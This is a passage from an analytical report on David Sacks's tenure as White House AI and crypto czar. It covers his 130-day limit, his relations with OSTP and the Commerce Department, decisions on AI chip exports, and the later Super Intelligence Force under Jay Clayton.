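Shontell argued that some conflict of interest was acceptable in exchange for expertise. She recalled that Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, had asked Mark Zuckerberg at a 2018 Senate hearing how Facebook made money. She suggested that an experienced AI investor would be a better choice to shape AI policy, and thought it unlikely that someone as rich as Sacks had taken an unpaid job mainly to make money. Sacks told her that Washington had too many think-tank intellectuals with "little real-world experience", who did not understand how much some of their ideas might harm technology companies.

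Many technology investors would probably refuse a government job if they had to leave their firms, and Sacks had made staying at Craft a condition of joining. But the argument supports hiring experts more than the terms Sacks received. He could have brought the same knowledge to the job after selling more of his AI investments, or with the value of his remaining stakes made public. Shontell herself called for "radical transparency" from people close to the president.

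### Did the limit force him out in March 2026?

Trump named Sacks co-chair of his science council, PCAST, on 25 March 2026. That day a senior presidential adviser told Fox Business that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". The next day Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had been given 130 days as a special government employee (SGE) and that "we've now used up that time", as quoted in PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*. An administration official confirmed to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Sacks was no longer czar. The adviser may have meant that Trump would keep asking Sacks for advice, whatever his title.

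*David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), a Verge account reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, noted that his long stay had raised questions about the limit. Bose wrote for Reuters that the limit applies to days worked, not to the length of the appointment. Sacks could therefore have followed the rule for all 14 months, but that does not explain why he had to leave when he did.

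If the White House counted from his appointment, a new 365-day period began around 20 January 2026. Only 66 calendar days of it had passed by 26 March, so he could not have used up a second 130-day allowance. The White House could have kept him as an SGE if it expected him to work no more than 130 days in the new period.

The moving window makes his explanation more plausible. If he worked 130 days between late March 2025 and late March 2026, he had none left on the day he resigned. But his oldest days would have kept dropping out of the count, so he could have returned after a pause or worked less often. At two and a half days a week, he could have stayed indefinitely.

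Bankless (2026), a crypto newsletter, similarly called the exact reason for his departure a mystery, since nothing prevents the government from extending or renewing such an appointment. The limit would have forced a change only if Sacks or the White House expected him to keep working more than half-time. He would then have had to become a regular employee, and Craft could no longer have paid him for his government work.

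Sacks may have had other motives for leaving. Earlier that month he had publicly urged the United States to "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, something prominent administration figures rarely did. Bose mentioned the remark but did not give it as a reason for Sacks's exit. Sacks said that co-chairing PCAST would let him advise on a wider range of technologies than AI. He most likely preferred that role to a second year as a part-time czar, and the 130-day limit gave him a convenient time to move.

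## How the post worked beside OSTP and the Commerce Department

Sacks shared responsibility for AI policy with OSTP and the Commerce Department, both much better equipped than his post. Published documents show who signed each decision, but it is harder to establish who persuaded whom, because most of that evidence comes from the participants or from anonymous sources.

### The appointments of 22 December 2024

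Seventeen days after choosing Sacks, Trump named four more people to his technology team. Nextgov's *Trump announces more tech policy team members* (2024) gave the full list:

- Michael Kratsios, as OSTP director and APST.
- Lynne Parker, as executive director of PCAST and counselor to the OSTP director.
- Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist, as senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP.
- Bo Hines, a former congressional candidate, as executive director of a crypto council that Sacks would chair.

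Trump wrote that the team would be "working in conjunction with" Sacks, which did not place any of them under him. Axios reported that Kratsios, the science adviser, would be "advising" Sacks, which would have made Kratsios the junior of the two. The January 2025 orders do not support that reading, since Trump gave Kratsios more to do on AI than he gave Sacks.

Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and came from Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models. As APST he could start work on inauguration day, but he needed Senate confirmation to direct OSTP, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Michael Kratsios, Lynne Parker for tech and science roles*. The Senate confirmed him 74 to 25 on 25 March 2025. He then ran OSTP full-time, an office that Congress set up in 1976 and funds every year. Sacks did not need a confirmation hearing for his post,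 which came with no comparable office.

Krishnan worked in Kratsios's office, but Trump said Krishnan would work closely with Sacks and help coordinate AI policy across the government. Sacks was part-time, so Krishnan, a full-time adviser at OSTP, was probably the closest thing he had to a deputy on AI. Parker, who would run PCAST's daily business, also advised Kratsios, so Sacks would depend on OSTP's people even in the council that Trump had promised him.

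Sacks had a clearer line of command on crypto. Hines became executive director of the working group that Sacks chaired, and Patrick Witt took over when Hines left in August 2025.

### Was the czar's post part of OSTP?

The documents indicate that Sacks's post was outside OSTP. Some accounts place it inside, an easy mistake because Krishnan worked there. Trump's orders list the Special Advisor separately from the APST, and the White House counsel signed Sacks's ethics waivers, although OSTP has its own lawyers. The crypto working group belonged to the National Economic Council. *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (Curi, 2026) also described Sacks as having served "in the White House".

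Sacks therefore most likely belonged to the White House Office, the president's immediate staff, and worked beside OSTP. The personnel form that Warren and her colleagues requested in September 2025 would show whether this is correct, but the White House has not published it.

### Joint work on the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the best-documented case of Sacks and OSTP working together. OSTP asked the public for ideas in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments. Dean Ball, who joined the office that April, has described himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) credited Krishnan with shaping the plan. Ball and Krishnan both worked at OSTP, so most of the known drafting happened there.

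Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. They held the three posts to which Trump had assigned the plan in January. No public draft shows which passages Sacks wrote or changed. The plan matches his public arguments for faster construction of data centres, fewer rules and more exports of American technology, but Kratsios and Krishnan argued for much the same things.

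The plan recommends more than 90 actions for departments and standing offices to carry out, many of them assigned to Commerce. The department's testing unit, CAISI, was to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, and the department was to strengthen its enforcement of chip controls. On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI systems. He put the Commerce Secretary in charge of the programme and told him to consult the Secretary of State and the OSTP director. Sacks had helped set the agenda, but he did not manage the agencies that had to act on it.

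### What Commerce could do that Sacks could not

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive products, software or technical designs abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can punish companies that ship without a required licence. BIS can also quickly restrict a single product by sending its manufacturer a letter requiring a licence to export it. Sacks could recommend these steps but had no authority to take them himself.

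CAISI has weaker powers. It tests models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release on its own authority. It has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no public reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

### Three decisions on AI chips

A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, arguing that the caps would drive friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary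 who runs BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. Commerce took the legal action, but it did not say in the announcement who had made the final decision.

Trump toured the Gulf that same week, and on 15 May the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for a huge AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Sacks took part in the talks and publicly defended the Gulf deals. He dismissed fears that the chips would be smuggled, saying they sit in two-ton server racks that inspectors can count. The New York Times investigation of his holdings reported that he had backed sending 500,000 chips to the Emirates, and that the number alarmed unnamed White House colleagues who feared China would gain access to them.

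Even with the agreement, exporters still needed licences to ship chips. In November 2025 Commerce authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. It had taken Commerce six months to approve this small part of the quantity under discussion in May, though American firms building in the region could get separate licences.

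**Nvidia's sales to China.** In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took his objections to Trump. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Sacks argued publicly that the H20 was outdated and that selling it would keep the Chinese firm Huawei from taking the whole market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also defended the sales on television.

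In August, Trump said he had negotiated for the government to receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the chip. In December, he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25% share for the United States. He added that Commerce was working out the details, and BIS published the necessary change to its licensing policy in January 2026. In this case, the clearest of the three, Huang and Sacks argued for the sales, Trump decided, and Commerce put the decision into legal effect.

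### Did Sacks set the direction?

Sacks wanted looser controls in all three cases, and the government loosened them each time. Basu (2026) gives him much of the credit, writing in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that he helped build Trump's original AI agenda on the premise that the country should move fast, remove regulatory barriers and treat China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. The Revolving Door Project went further and accused him of "steering" AI policy to benefit industry.

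The outcomes alone cannot prove this, because Nvidia, Lutnick and eventually Trump wanted the same things. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also "long played a central role" in AI policymaking. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions". Desai had an obvious reason to present the president as independent, but the evidence on chips partly supports his claim.

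In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that Rubio and other senior advisers had talked Trump out of discussing sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series, at his meeting with China's president. The report shows that advisers other than Sacks could stop a sale that Nvidia wanted, though it does not show that Sacks lost an argument.

Sacks probably supplied much of the argument for a policy Trump already favoured. His influence was greatest when the decision was Trump's and Trump had not yet settled on a position. It was weaker when a department had to process licences or when security officials united against a proposal.

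### What changed after March 2026

Nobody took the czar title for six months after Sacks gave it up. Krishnan "carried the torch" for him inside the White House, in Curi's phrase, until he too prepared to leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy. Much of the coordinating work passed to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who, unlike Sacks, was a full-time official with authority over the White House staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described her as the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, a period that began at about the time Sacks left.

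Sacks kept his access to Trump, and the best evidence of his influence as an outsider dates from the spring. White House officials, alarmed by the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. Basu reported that they planned a 90-day review, and that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that this was too long. The order Trump signed in June called for voluntary access of up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

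The voluntary wording did little to limit Commerce. Without needing a new law or a czar, the department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's analysis called the overall result a licensing system in practice.

The episode shows that Commerce held the government's strongest tool over AI developers both before and after Sacks left. It is not good evidence that he had lost influence, because he had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would suit it, and no public record shows whether he opposed the action against the company.

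By October, Commerce had also reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the voluntary process, according to unnamed sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The article reports that Wiles and Bessent were among those who had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, were among those who feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition.

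Duster, by contrast, wrote that Sacks had backed the idea of a slowdown after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raised it in September. Her evidence was a post in which he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The post makes more sense as a challenge to the companies to slow down on their own without asking for government rules, a reading that fits everything else he said in 2026.

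### Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 19 September 2026 Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and appoint a new AI czar. Curi's sources said the announcement surprised Trump's advisers. Possible candidates included Krishnan, Michael, Bessent and Chamath Palihapitiya, a co-host of *All-In*. People close to Sacks doubted that he would return. Curi expected Trump to favour someone already in government because of investment conflicts, since a candidate from the industry might have to sell private holdings first.

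Trump chose Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman whom the Senate had confirmed as director of national intelligence in July. The administration had discussed letting him keep that job, according to CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*, and he did. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, set out the design of the task force, which differs from Sacks's post in almost every respect:

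| | Sacks's post | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Part-time adviser who stayed at his investment firm | Director of national intelligence |
| Deputies | None named in the orders | Three vice chairs |
| Reporting line | Not stated in 2024; crypto report went through the economic adviser | Trump and his chief of staff |
| First major task on AI | Action plan in 180 days, with two other officials | Report on risks and opportunities in 120 days |
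| Crypto | Half of the title | No part in the announced mandate |
| Sacks's role | Head | Outside adviser |

The vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. (Curi called Kupor a co-chair, but Riley's account of the structure is more detailed.) Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth will also serve. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice joins Sacks as an outside adviser.

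Clayton's task force looks more like the crypto working group that Sacks chaired than like Sacks's AI role, because several members run agencies with legal powers of their own. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies. But Clayton gains no new power over those agencies by leading the task force, and he has no authority as intelligence director to regulate AI companies. The task force will recommend ways for agencies to use their existing powers, including after security breaches. Kupor told Curi that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

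Riley did not list Kratsios or Lutnick as members. This is surprising, because OSTP had a part in the Action Plan and Commerce controls both model reviews and export licences. The list may be incomplete, and Clayton can work with both men without giving them seats. But if they are not members, he will have the same problem Sacks had of depending on departments he does not run.

The mandate is also broader than Sacks's in that Trump told the group to coordinate the government's contacts with consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quoted Clayton as saying that the aim was to stay ahead in superintelligence, Trump's preferred word for AI, while putting the interests of the American people first. Under its charter, the group is to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats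 to our society", where "SI" is short for superintelligence. It is also to prevent overregulation, a goal Sacks could support without changing his views.

The reporting line soon became uncertain. On 6 November, about three weeks after the group's first official meeting, Trump announced that Wiles would leave as chief of staff for a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Clayton still answered to Trump, but he had lost the official who had been coordinating the administration's AI work.
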